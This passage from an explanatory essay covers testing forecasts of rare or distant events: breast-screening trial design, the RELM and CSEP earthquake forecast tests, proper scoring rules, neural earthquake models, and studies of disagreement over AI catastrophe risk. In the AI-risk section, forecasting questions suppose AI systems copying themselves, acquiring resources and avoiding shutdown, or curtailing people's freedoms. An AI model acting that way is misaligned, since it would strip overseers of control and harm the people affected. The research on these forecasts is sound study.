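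The benefit may also depend on age. Among women with the most common type of tumour, which responds to hormones but not to drugs against a protein called HER2, chemotherapy's advantage was 5.0 points in those aged 50 or younger and 0.2 points in older women. Piccart and colleagues warn that this analysis was exploratory and included too few patients. They also suggest that chemotherapy may have helped younger women by suppressing their ovaries, which hormone treatment could do instead. If so, the gene test could have correctly identified tumours that didn't themselves need chemotherapy, even though the women who had it did better.

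### Could a trial do this with AI and doctors?

No trial appears to have randomised disagreements between clinicians and an AI system in both directions. ScreenTrustMRI came closest by randomising women whom radiologists had cleared but an AI tool had scored highly. It did not include women whom a radiologist suspected of having cancer but the AI tool had scored low.

Randomly assigning women to the AI system's or the radiologists' verdict is harder to justify ethically when only the radiologist suspects cancer, because some women would be sent home when a doctor wanted to examine them. When only the AI system suspects cancer, women assigned to the radiologists' verdict get the care they would have had anyway, and the others get an extra examination. A hospital could justify sending women home against a radiologist's advice only with good evidence that such suspicions are nearly always false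 alarms, and with a rule for stopping early if cancers appeared in those women.

In MINDACT, both options carried a serious risk, and doctors were genuinely unsure which was worse. Assigning patients by chance is hard to defend without that uncertainty, and pointless when a quick, safe test could settle the dispute. For example, if an AI system flags a possible brain haemorrhage that a doctor doubts, the hospital should order another scan.

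Consent matters more here than it did in MASAI, where an ethics authority waived written consent and women could opt out. Few women would be happy to leave a recall to chance once they knew that one reader suspected cancer, so researchers could explain the design and ask for written consent before anyone reads the mammogram.

A trial of the easier dispute, in which only the AI flags a woman, would still have to be large. Suppose that 1.3% of these women would be diagnosed with cancer within two years if sent home, the same rate as for dismissed flags in Norway, and that recalling them at once would halve the number diagnosed later. The trial would then need about 7,200 disputed flags, four times as many as radiologists dismissed in ScreenTrustCAD. At the rate of dismissed flags in that Stockholm study, the trial would have to screen about 220,000 women, all with the same version of the software.

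## Earthquakes: testing forecasts of rare events

Seismologists have run registered tests of their forecasts for two decades. They have to wait for earthquakes, whereas a screening trial that needs more cancers can enrol more women. Most of these tests compared experts' statistical models with each other, not experts with AI. But anyone who tests AI forecasts of rare events will also find that the events that matter most may not happen during the test.

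### The Californian experiment

The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) working group formed in 2000 to improve estimates of earthquake hazard in California. Nobody can say when a particular earthquake will strike, so the group's members forecast how many earthquakes to expect in each place. They submitted their forecasts before 1 January 2006, and the test ran for five years. In *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts*, Sachs, Lee and colleagues (2012) call this the first competitive test of earthquake forecasts made in advance.

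The organisers divided California and its surroundings into 7,682 map cells, each about 11 km across, and magnitudes from 4.95 upwards into 41 bands. A full forecast gave an expected number of earthquakes for each magnitude band in each cell, or 314,962 numbers in all. Most were tiny. In a forecast of 30 earthquakes in total, the average entry is about 0.0001.

Nobody could change a forecast once the test had begun. One team found errors in its forecast and sent a corrected version in November 2006. The organisers left the original in the contest and started a second contest for the corrected version, counting only earthquakes that happened after it arrived (Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues, 2010, *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment*).

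RELM's successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), has run similar tests in several countries. Researchers usually submit a computer program instead of a table of numbers. A testing centre runs every program automatically on the same earthquake data and stores all the inputs, so anyone can repeat the test.

To compare two forecasts, CSEP calculates the information gain per earthquake. Suppose *N* earthquakes occur. For each one, *a* and *b* are the numbers that models A and B gave for the cell and magnitude band in which it occurred:

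Information gain of A over B = average of ln(*a*/*b*) − (total A expected − total B expected)/*N*

The gain is the difference between the two models' log scores, divided by the number of earthquakes. The first term raises a model's score for forecasting more earthquakes where they happened. The second prevents a model from scoring better just by raising all its forecasts. If A forecast twice as many earthquakes as B wherever one struck, and both forecast the same total, A's gain over B is ln 2, or about 0.69.

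### Gains that vanished

The five-year test had 31 target earthquakes. The best forecast was HKJ, by Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson. It smooths the locations of earthquakes of magnitude 2 or greater since 1981 into a map of where larger ones should occur.

The 31 earthquakes provide less evidence than 31 unrelated earthquakes would. One was a magnitude 7.2 earthquake just south of the US-Mexico border in April 2010. Sachs and colleagues consider eight others almost certain to be its aftershocks, and eight more belonged to an earlier swarm nearby. More than half of the test therefore depended on how well each model had forecast one small area.

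Researchers then tried to improve on HKJ by making hybrids, in which they multiplied HKJ's number for each cell by a factor that rose with another model's number. They chose the strength of this adjustment to fit the earthquakes of 2006–2010. Some hybrids beat HKJ on those same earthquakes by a statistically significant margin, even after a penalty for the extra parameters.

Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, tested 16 hybrids and 6 original models on the next ten years, which had 40 target earthquakes. None was significantly better than HKJ. Three of the hybrids that had looked most promising did worse than HKJ:

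| Model combined with HKJ | What it uses | Gain over HKJ, 2006–2010 (retrospective) | Gain over HKJ, 2011–2020 (prospective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Faults and plate movements | about +0.25 | −0.42 |
| PI | Places where earthquake activity had fluctuated | about +0.25 | −0.71 |
| SHEN (southern California) | Deformation of the ground | about +0.5 | −0.68 |

A gain of −0.71 means that, per earthquake, the observed pattern was about half as likely under the hybrid as under HKJ. David Rhoades, who had led the work on the hybrids, was among those who reported this result.

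Bayona and colleagues suspect that the hybrids failed mainly because their makers had tuned them to so few earthquakes, 31 for all of California and 22 for the south. A global hybrid called GEAR1 supports this explanation. Its makers tuned it to 1,085 earthquakes, and it continued to outperform the models it combines on the next 651.

The decade was also unusual. California's major known faults produced no large earthquakes, which put models that rely on faults at a disadvantage. There were fewer earthquakes overall, with 40 above the threshold compared with 83 in the 1990s. The southern hybrids forecast 44 earthquakes per decade, but their test areas had only 13 and 16. The ten-year test showed that the hybrids' retrospective gains were unreliable, but it may have been too short to judge the ideas behind the models.

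### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose one side says an event has a 2% chance and the other says 1%. If 2% is right, the formula for expected information gives

0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

per forecast. An expected likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 therefore takes about 765 independent forecasts, of which about 15 will be followed by an event. With 0.2% against 0.1%, it takes about 7,750 forecasts, but still about 15 events.

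For rare events, the number of events needed depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two forecasts. The table shows how many events to expect by the time the likelihood ratio should reach 20 to 1.

| Higher forecast divided by lower | Events, if the higher is right | Events, if the lower is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 42 | about 32 |
| 2 | about 15 | about 10 |
| 5 | about 4 | about 1 |
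| 10 | about 2 | fewer than 1 |

When the lower forecast is right, much of the evidence comes from events that don't happen. If one side forecasts ten times as many events as the other, the test only has to run until the higher forecast implies four or five events, so a side that predicts frequent disasters can lose fairly quickly. If the forecasts differ by a factor of 1.5, the two sides may have to wait for dozens of events.

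How long that takes depends on the size of the earthquake. According to the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. Sachs and colleagues use it to estimate that California has about 2.5 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more a year. At that rate, it takes about 6 years to get 15 of them, 60 years to get 15 of magnitude 6 or more, and 600 years to get 15 of magnitude 7 or more. RELM set its threshold near 5 because only about one earthquake of magnitude 6 or more was likely in five years.

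Real tests of earthquake forecasts often end without a clear result. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) describe a case where the test usually can't separate two forecasts that differ by a factor of three. One forecast gives each of 10,000 cells a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other gives a third of that, so the expected totals are 10 earthquakes and about 3. With 95% confidence intervals, an analyst can prefer the first forecast only if more than 12 earthquakes occur, and the second only if fewer than 2 do. If the first forecast is exactly right, there will be more than 12 earthquakes only about 21% of the time. If the second is right, there will be fewer than 2 only about 15% of the time.

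### Counting smaller earthquakes

Because large earthquakes are rare, researchers usually test forecasts on smaller ones too. Between August 2007 and August 2018, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) ran 27 models that forecast the next day's earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or higher in California. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* reports the results for more than 50,000 daily forecasts and 597 earthquakes. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the observed number of earthquakes, two-thirds with their locations and 95% with their magnitudes. Newer models and models calibrated on smaller earthquakes did best.

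A higher magnitude threshold would have left very few earthquakes to score. California had 131 earthquakes above magnitude 3.95 from January 2013 to July 2016 but only 7 above 4.95, according to the study's supplement by Bayona, Serafini and colleagues. Those 131 earthquakes still provide less evidence than 131 independent events would, because small earthquakes cluster too. In one earlier period, 214 earthquakes fell in 89 map cells.

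This remedy works only if a model that forecasts small earthquakes well also forecasts large ones well. The best evidence for this is HKJ, which draws on earthquakes down to magnitude 2 and gave the best forecasts of those above 4.95 in both Californian tests. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2023) later found in *Are Regionally Calibrated Seismicity Models More Informative than Global Models?* that a similar model based on small earthquakes was also among the best in Italy.

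But "large" in these tests mostly means magnitude 5, which seldom does much damage. The same 2023 study also includes the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Kaikōura, New Zealand, in 2016. GEAR1 was the best model in New Zealand overall, with a gain of about 0.5 per earthquake over the national hazard model. The national model did better on the Kaikōura earthquake because it included information about nearby faults, while GEAR1 did better on a group of earthquakes of about magnitude 5, some 170 km away. A government that chose its model by average score would have chosen the one that did worse on the earthquake it most needed to prepare for. One earthquake can't show that fault-based models are generally better for large earthquakes, but it does show that ranking models by average score can give a different result from ranking them on a large earthquake.

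The assumption is also hard to check from the forecasts. Sachs and colleagues found that in the RELM forecasts, the share of earthquakes expected in each cell depended weakly or not at all on magnitude. The forecasters had in effect used the same map for magnitude 5 and magnitude 7. A test based mostly on magnitude 5 earthquakes can show that the map is good for that magnitude, but it doesn't test the forecasters' reasons for using the map at magnitude 7.

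A magnitude threshold can also be too low, because networks miss many small earthquakes, especially in remote areas. Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, studied weekly forecasts for the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia, where the records are complete only from about magnitude 4.5. One of the models was ETAS (epidemic-type aftershock sequence), the standard model of aftershocks, in which every earthquake temporarily raises the chance of others nearby. Over a test period of 144 weeks, Alim counted the times a map cell had three or more earthquakes in a week. ETAS implied 0.72 such cases, but six occurred, 8.3 times as many. Lowering the threshold to magnitude 3 reduced this factor to 2.8, so the added data made a serious fault in the model look much milder.

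### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* why scoring forecasts only on the occasions when a large event happened rewards the wrong forecasters. Their examples include the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter, after a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015.

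Serafini and colleagues put the estimated chance of a damaging earthquake near L'Aquila, in the days before one struck, at roughly 0.1%. Suppose that one forecaster correctly gives a 0.1% chance every day for 1,000 days, another gives 50% every day, and one earthquake occurs. On the day of the earthquake, the first has a Brier score of 0.998 and the second 0.25, so the second looks far better, since lower scores are better. Over all 1,000 days, the first averages 0.001 and the second 0.25. People reviewing the forecasts after a disaster would probably not examine the other 999 days, when the second forecaster gave a 50% chance and no earthquake occurred.

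Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. A "perfect" forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added a large constant to each of those forecasts. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as high over all outcomes (6.96 against 0.67), but it was lower on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12). The comparison of hurricane forecasts has the same weakness, because it covered only storms that intensified rapidly.

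For a yes-or-no event, the solution is to compute the Brier or log score over every occasion, including those when the event didn't happen. An analyst can also safely select cases by their forecast instead of their outcome, as in the earlier check on drug trials given about a 70% chance of success.

When forecasters also predict how large an event will be, a proper weighted score can emphasise extreme outcomes. One example is the censored likelihood score. If the outcome is above a chosen threshold, the forecaster's score depends on the probability she gave to an outcome of about that size. If it is below, her score depends only on the total probability she gave to staying below. She gains nothing from describing ordinary outcomes in detail, but false alarms still lower her score. Under this score, the perfect forecaster in the simulation easily beat the extremist.

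However, weighted scores do not create more evidence. In several of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary log score detected which forecast was right at least as well as the weighted scores did. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) argues that weighting can still help when a forecast is good for extremes and poor elsewhere, which could well be true of a model that uses faults. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a similar method for single-number forecasts.

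CSEP has used a score that can favour the wrong forecast. In the parimutuel gambling score, forecasters bet on each cell and share out the stakes, so each one's score depends on the others' forecasts. Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is improper when three or more forecasts compete. Ranking forecasts by their scores against a shared reference forecast can also favour the wrong one. In the example with 10,000 cells, they added a reference forecast that was five times too high. When the 0.1% forecast was exactly right, the score significantly favoured its rival about a third of the time and almost never favoured the correct forecast. The reference was so inaccurate that the forecast furthest from it won the most.

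### Machine-learned forecasts

ETAS is a strong baseline, although neural networks might be expected to do well against it because it has only a handful of adjustable parameters and the number of recorded earthquakes has grown enormously. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) reports that ETAS has performed consistently well in CSEP's tests and that agencies in countries including Japan, Italy and New Zealand use it for their forecasts.

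Stockman and colleagues compared ETAS with five neural models on Californian earthquakes from 1971 to 2021. None of the five models beat ETAS, although earlier papers had reported good results for all of them. Those papers had not compared the models with ETAS, and several had used a flawed Japanese dataset that left out the period around the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 as an outlier. The dataset also alternated training and test periods, so a model could learn from the aftershocks of an earthquake it later had to forecast. Two other neural models, which forecast when earthquakes will happen but not where, had shown moderate gains over a version of ETAS with the same limit.

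All these comparisons were retrospective. Alim's study comes closer to a registered test. An earlier version reported that a neural network beat simpler models, but Alim found that five of the six effects in its results table changed sign when the network started training from different random numbers. The network kept an advantage over a linear model that allowed for each cell's usual level of activity, but that advantage was not significant and came from a single week in a single cell, out of 4,420 cases.

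Alim then finalized the analysis, wrote down predictions and only afterwards downloaded the records of earthquakes from 2024 to September 2026. The paper reports that three of the predictions failed. The standard version of ETAS again underestimated the chance of busy weeks. The neural network passed that check, but so did a version of ETAS with one extra parameter to allow for clustering. The network's success therefore seems to have come from describing clustering better, which does not require a neural network. The records were already in a public catalogue, so the test was blind only because Alim had not looked at them.

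*A Benchmark Database of Ten Years of Prospective Next-Day Earthquake Forecasts* (2025) makes CSEP's daily forecasts public, so developers can compare new models with them. Serafini (2026) did this with UCERF3-ETAS, a newer model that adds information about California's faults to ETAS, and found that it beat the older models in most periods. But only the older models' forecasts were made before the earthquakes. Seismologists call a test pseudo-prospective if the outcomes are already known but the model receives only data from before each forecast. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) treats such tests as preparation for a prospective one.

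If a neural model had a true gain of 0.1 per earthquake over ETAS, the expected likelihood ratio in a prospective test would reach 20 to 1 after about 30 independent earthquakes. California had about 54 earthquakes a year above magnitude 3.95 during CSEP's daily test, so a year or two would be enough even if clustering cut the information they provide by more than half. For earthquakes above magnitude 6, the same test would take more than a century.

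## Long-range AI risk: when the outcome is decades away

People who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity by 2100 will get only one answer, near the end of the century. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people on opposite sides of that question. All of them were human, but a disagreement between an AI system and experts about 2100 would take just as long to settle.

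*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

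The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little influence on the concerned group's small change. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the growing policy response to AI as the reason.

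The two sides seem to have understood each other, since each could summarise the other's best arguments. The sceptics thought that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned group thought that humanity would survive only if many things went right, and that past rates of disaster are a poor guide to a technology that could surpass human intelligence.

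### What the outcome in 2100 would show

The sceptics gave a 99.88% probability to there being no catastrophe, and the concerned group gave 80%. If no catastrophe occurs, the likelihood ratio will be 0.9988/0.80, or about 1.25 to 1 in the sceptics' favour. A reader who started with no preference between the two forecasts would then be about 56% confident in the sceptics' forecast. Reaching 20 to 1 would require seeing 14 independent worlds get through the century without a catastrophe.

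A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by 0.20/0.0012, or about 167 to 1, but there might be nobody left to calculate the ratio.

The outcome also can't show which sceptic was right. Their final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2%. If humanity survives the century, that would favour the lowest forecast over the median of 0.12% by only 1.001 to 1. Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a podcast by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. One sceptic who had raised a forecast a hundredfold, to 0.0001%, said the latest change had "frankly very little in the way of logic".

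A question about less extreme outcomes would be somewhat more informative. The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The table shows each group's median forecast for at least one of these happening.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
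| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

If none of these happened before 2100, the likelihood ratio would be 1.4 to 1 for the sceptics. If any did, it would be 4.6 to 1 for the concerned group, and in most cases people would survive to learn from it. The table also shows that much of the dispute is about timing. The two groups nearly agree about the next thousand years, but the sceptics expect most of the danger after 2100, when none of today's forecasters will be alive.

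### The search for cruxes

The participants therefore looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered sooner and whose answers should change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, most of them for questions that would resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of the resulting questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated what each participant's forecast should be if the answer was no.

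*Value of information* measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Write *u* for her current forecast of catastrophe, *c* for the probability she gives to a yes, and *r* for her forecast after hearing the answer. What she gains from an answer is the relative entropy from the section on test design:

Gain(*r*) = *r* ln(*r*/*u*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *u*))

Value of information = *c* × Gain(*r* if yes) + (1 − *c*) × Gain(*r* if no)

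The value of information from a short-term question is the improvement a forecaster expects in her log score on the catastrophe question when she learns the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 15.7%. The expected gains in her log score are 0.0184 in the first case and 0.0062 in the second, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0062, or about 0.0104.

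To put that number in context, the researchers divide it by the value of being told for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For Alice that would be worth 0.50, so the crux is worth about 2% of the maximum. (They use base-10 logarithms, which change the values but not the percentage.)

The real cruxes had similarly low values. This table gives each group's median chance of a yes by 2030 and the median value of the answer as a percentage of the maximum.

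| Question | Concerned: chance | Sceptics: chance | Concerned: value | Sceptics: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0 |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
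| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Each group's most valuable question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median sceptic would learn nothing if the safety researchers changed their minds.

The last row shows why finding a crux is hard. The two sides make very different near-term forecasts about government testing, so the question discriminates between them very well. A yes would favour the concerned group by 8 to 1, and a no would favour the sceptics by 4.5 to 1. But neither side's median participant would change their forecast for 2100, whatever the answer.

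The participants also disagreed about what some answers would mean. Ten of the 22 thought economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, because it would be a sign of very powerful AI. Eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and some argued that such growth would show people could control powerful AI. Four thought it would make no difference.

### How much a crux could narrow the gap

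*Value of discrimination* measures how much two people expect to disagree once they know the answer, compared with now. If their forecasts are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is what each would gain in log score by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right, added together. This simplifies to

*D* = (*a* − *b*) × (ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)))

Value of discrimination = *D* now − (*p* × *D* if yes + (1 − *p*) × *D* if no)

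Here *p* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a yes, calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they should expect to disagree less once they know the answer.

The best crux was the question in the table's first row, about an evaluation by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or by a similar group. For this question, the typical pair from opposite sides was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both aliases).

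| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability is about 22%. Disagreement is 1.135 now, 1.603 after a yes and 0.923 after a no, so the expected disagreement is 0.22 × 1.603 + 0.78 × 0.923, or about 1.074, which is about 5% lower than now. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap narrows by 1.2 points, from 22.7 to 21.48. They seem to have applied the percentage reduction to the original gap. Averaging the two later gaps directly gives 21.7, a narrowing of 1.0 points.

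If the evaluators found these abilities, Blake would barely react and Yael would become more worried, so they would disagree more. They are expected to converge only because the evaluators are more likely not to find the abilities, which would reassure Yael. Karger says in the podcast that he "was saddest not to find strong evidence for" the idea that short-term questions could explain the dispute.

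The narrowing is so small for a mathematical reason. Yael's current forecast is already the average of her two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, and the same is true of Blake's. If they agreed on the chance of a yes, the expected gap would stay at exactly 22.7 points. A crux can narrow the expected gap only if the two sides disagree about its answer and at least one of them thinks the answer matters for 2100. The sceptics' forecasts are also so low that they are unlikely to rise much. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%.

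The answers to some questions would widen the gap. If the safety researchers don't halve their risk estimates (and both sides expect they won't), the concerned group would become slightly more worried, while the typical sceptic's view wouldn't change. For the typical pair, disagreement would rise by about 10%.

These calculations use each person's own probabilities, which may be wrong, so the researchers also calculated what the METR question would be worth to the sceptics if the concerned group's probability of a yes were right. The median value was about 120 times higher. In effect, the concerned group predicts that the sceptics will be more surprised than they expect, and the result will be known by the end of 2030.

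With only 11 people on each side, many of the rankings could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once, which might change their views much more than any one answer would.

### Better questions from interviews

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find better cruxes by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee named events, often at several dates, that would noticeably change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. The result is a "conditional tree", in which each event changes the probability of what follows. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight forecasters estimated how much they would learn from the outcomes.

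The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the 10 most popular suitable AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving in 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For questions resolving in 2050 to 2070, the ratio was 11, but it was not statistically significant.

The 2030 questions were still not very informative, even at nine times the value of the platform questions. The best one asked whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. It scored 3.6% of the maximum, so a forecaster who learned the answer would still expect to have about 96% of her uncertainty. The best platform question scored 0.28%. The platforms were also easy to beat, because they don't choose questions for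 what they reveal about extinction.

The eight forecasters were all relatively sceptical about AI risk, and they made some of their estimates in a minute or less. The study therefore shows only that interviews can produce questions that sceptics think would inform them. It will start to become clear in 2030 whether the answers change their minds.

### Equal records on short-range questions

Participants in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament disagreed in the same way as the later groups. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part and stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

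By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* These questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public, according to the institute's announcement. Both groups also expected slower AI progress than occurred. For example, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts predicted 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

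This result gives a reader no reason to trust one group over the other about 2100. The 38 questions were also a weak test of that dispute. Only some were about AI, and few can have been cruxes, because the organisers wrote them before anyone searched for cruxes and the two groups had often agreed about near-term AI while disagreeing about extinction. With so few questions, a real difference in skill could easily have gone undetected.

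The sceptics' low forecast for extinction by 2100 depends much more on what they expect to happen after AI surpasses people at most mental work than on how soon it does so. Several of them argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction, and faster progress than both groups expected weakens that argument. But the sceptics in the later project already gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks, compared with 88% from the concerned group. They think such an AI may stay under human control and may lack physical abilities, and that killing everyone would be very hard.

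The dispute would remain open even if one side clearly won on short-range questions. Suppose that by 2030 the sceptics are ahead by 20 to 1, and a reader who started with no preference wants to combine the two forecasts for 2100. If she assumes that skill at short-range questions carries over completely to long-range ones, she should be about 95% sure of the sceptics, and her combined estimate of the risk is 1.1%. If she thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that it carries over, and would have no preference if it didn't, her estimate is 8.3%. She cannot learn which assumption is right from anything that happens by 2030. The institute asks how far to trust whichever side proves right about 2030, but does not answer.

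One reader who commented on the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relies on theory because it is predicting a break with the past. That takes an argument with several steps, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has happened before. Another reader accepted that explanation but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to move smart people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. Both have a point, but the superforecasters' records come mostly from questions that resolved within two years.

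### Whether an AI forecaster's record carries over

Suppose an AI system that matches superforecasters on ForecastBench puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. Its record is evidence of its accuracy on questions that resolve within months. There is at least a little evidence of human accuracy over longer periods. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some types of question, but were much less accurate than they were over two years.

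No AI forecaster has a 25-year record, and developers will have replaced today's systems many times before any does. Testing today's models on questions from the past 25 years can't easily substitute for such a record, because the models have already read about what happened. A developer could train a model only on older text, but it would be a different forecaster from the one whose judgment is in question.

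Many questions about AI risk are also conditional, such as how likely a catastrophe is *if* governments require safety tests. In his November 2026 essay, Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute was working on a new test.

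Policymakers usually want to know whether the safety tests would *cause* the risk to fall, which is a harder question. As with the doubled drug dose, a conditional forecast can't show this, because governments might require tests only after AI had become alarming. An AI system could make separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in whether tests are required. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. This method works only if the list includes every circumstance that matters. According to Alexander, at least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works.

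AI progress seems unusually hard to forecast, even at short range. As an example of underestimating AI, Alexander cites a forecast from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November, the day after Alexander's essay appeared. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI system. The community behind Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

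A single miss of this kind doesn't prove that the forecasters were bad. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and people notice this forecast because the event happened (the forecaster's dilemma). A pattern of misses is more worrying. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. On this subject, a good general record seems to have been less useful than knowledge of the field. However, a burst of fast progress makes many forecasts wrong at once, so a long list of misses may be only a few independent ones.

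Participants in the 2023 project had answered a similar question. They estimated the chance that by 2030 an AI system would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or the Collatz conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is on the first two lists, so Alpöge's proof should make the answer yes, provided the project's panel agrees that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of it. The median sceptic had said 20% and the median concerned participant 10%, so a yes would favour the sceptics by 2 to 1.

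But knowing the answer had only 0.29% of the maximum value for the median concerned participant and none for the median sceptic. Even a result this famous in mathematics should therefore barely affect their disagreement about 2100.

### Relying on indicators

Nobody can wait until 2100 to settle a disagreement, so the obvious substitute is to watch the cruxes, the earlier events that people said would change their minds. This assumes that they judged correctly how each event bears on the final outcome, and that they will change their minds as they said.

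The 2023 project gives reasons to doubt both. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, so a yes went from raising their estimate of the risk to slightly lowering it. Concerned participants also often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but several lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers were paying more attention to AI.

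People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If the question is whether an AI "avoids shutdown", a concerned participant may picture it resisting a government, while a sceptic pictures a harmless incident that barely meets the definition. They could appear to disagree about what the event means even if they would react the same way to the actual incident. A detailed resolution rule reduces this problem but can't remove it.

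### Scoring forecasts without an outcome

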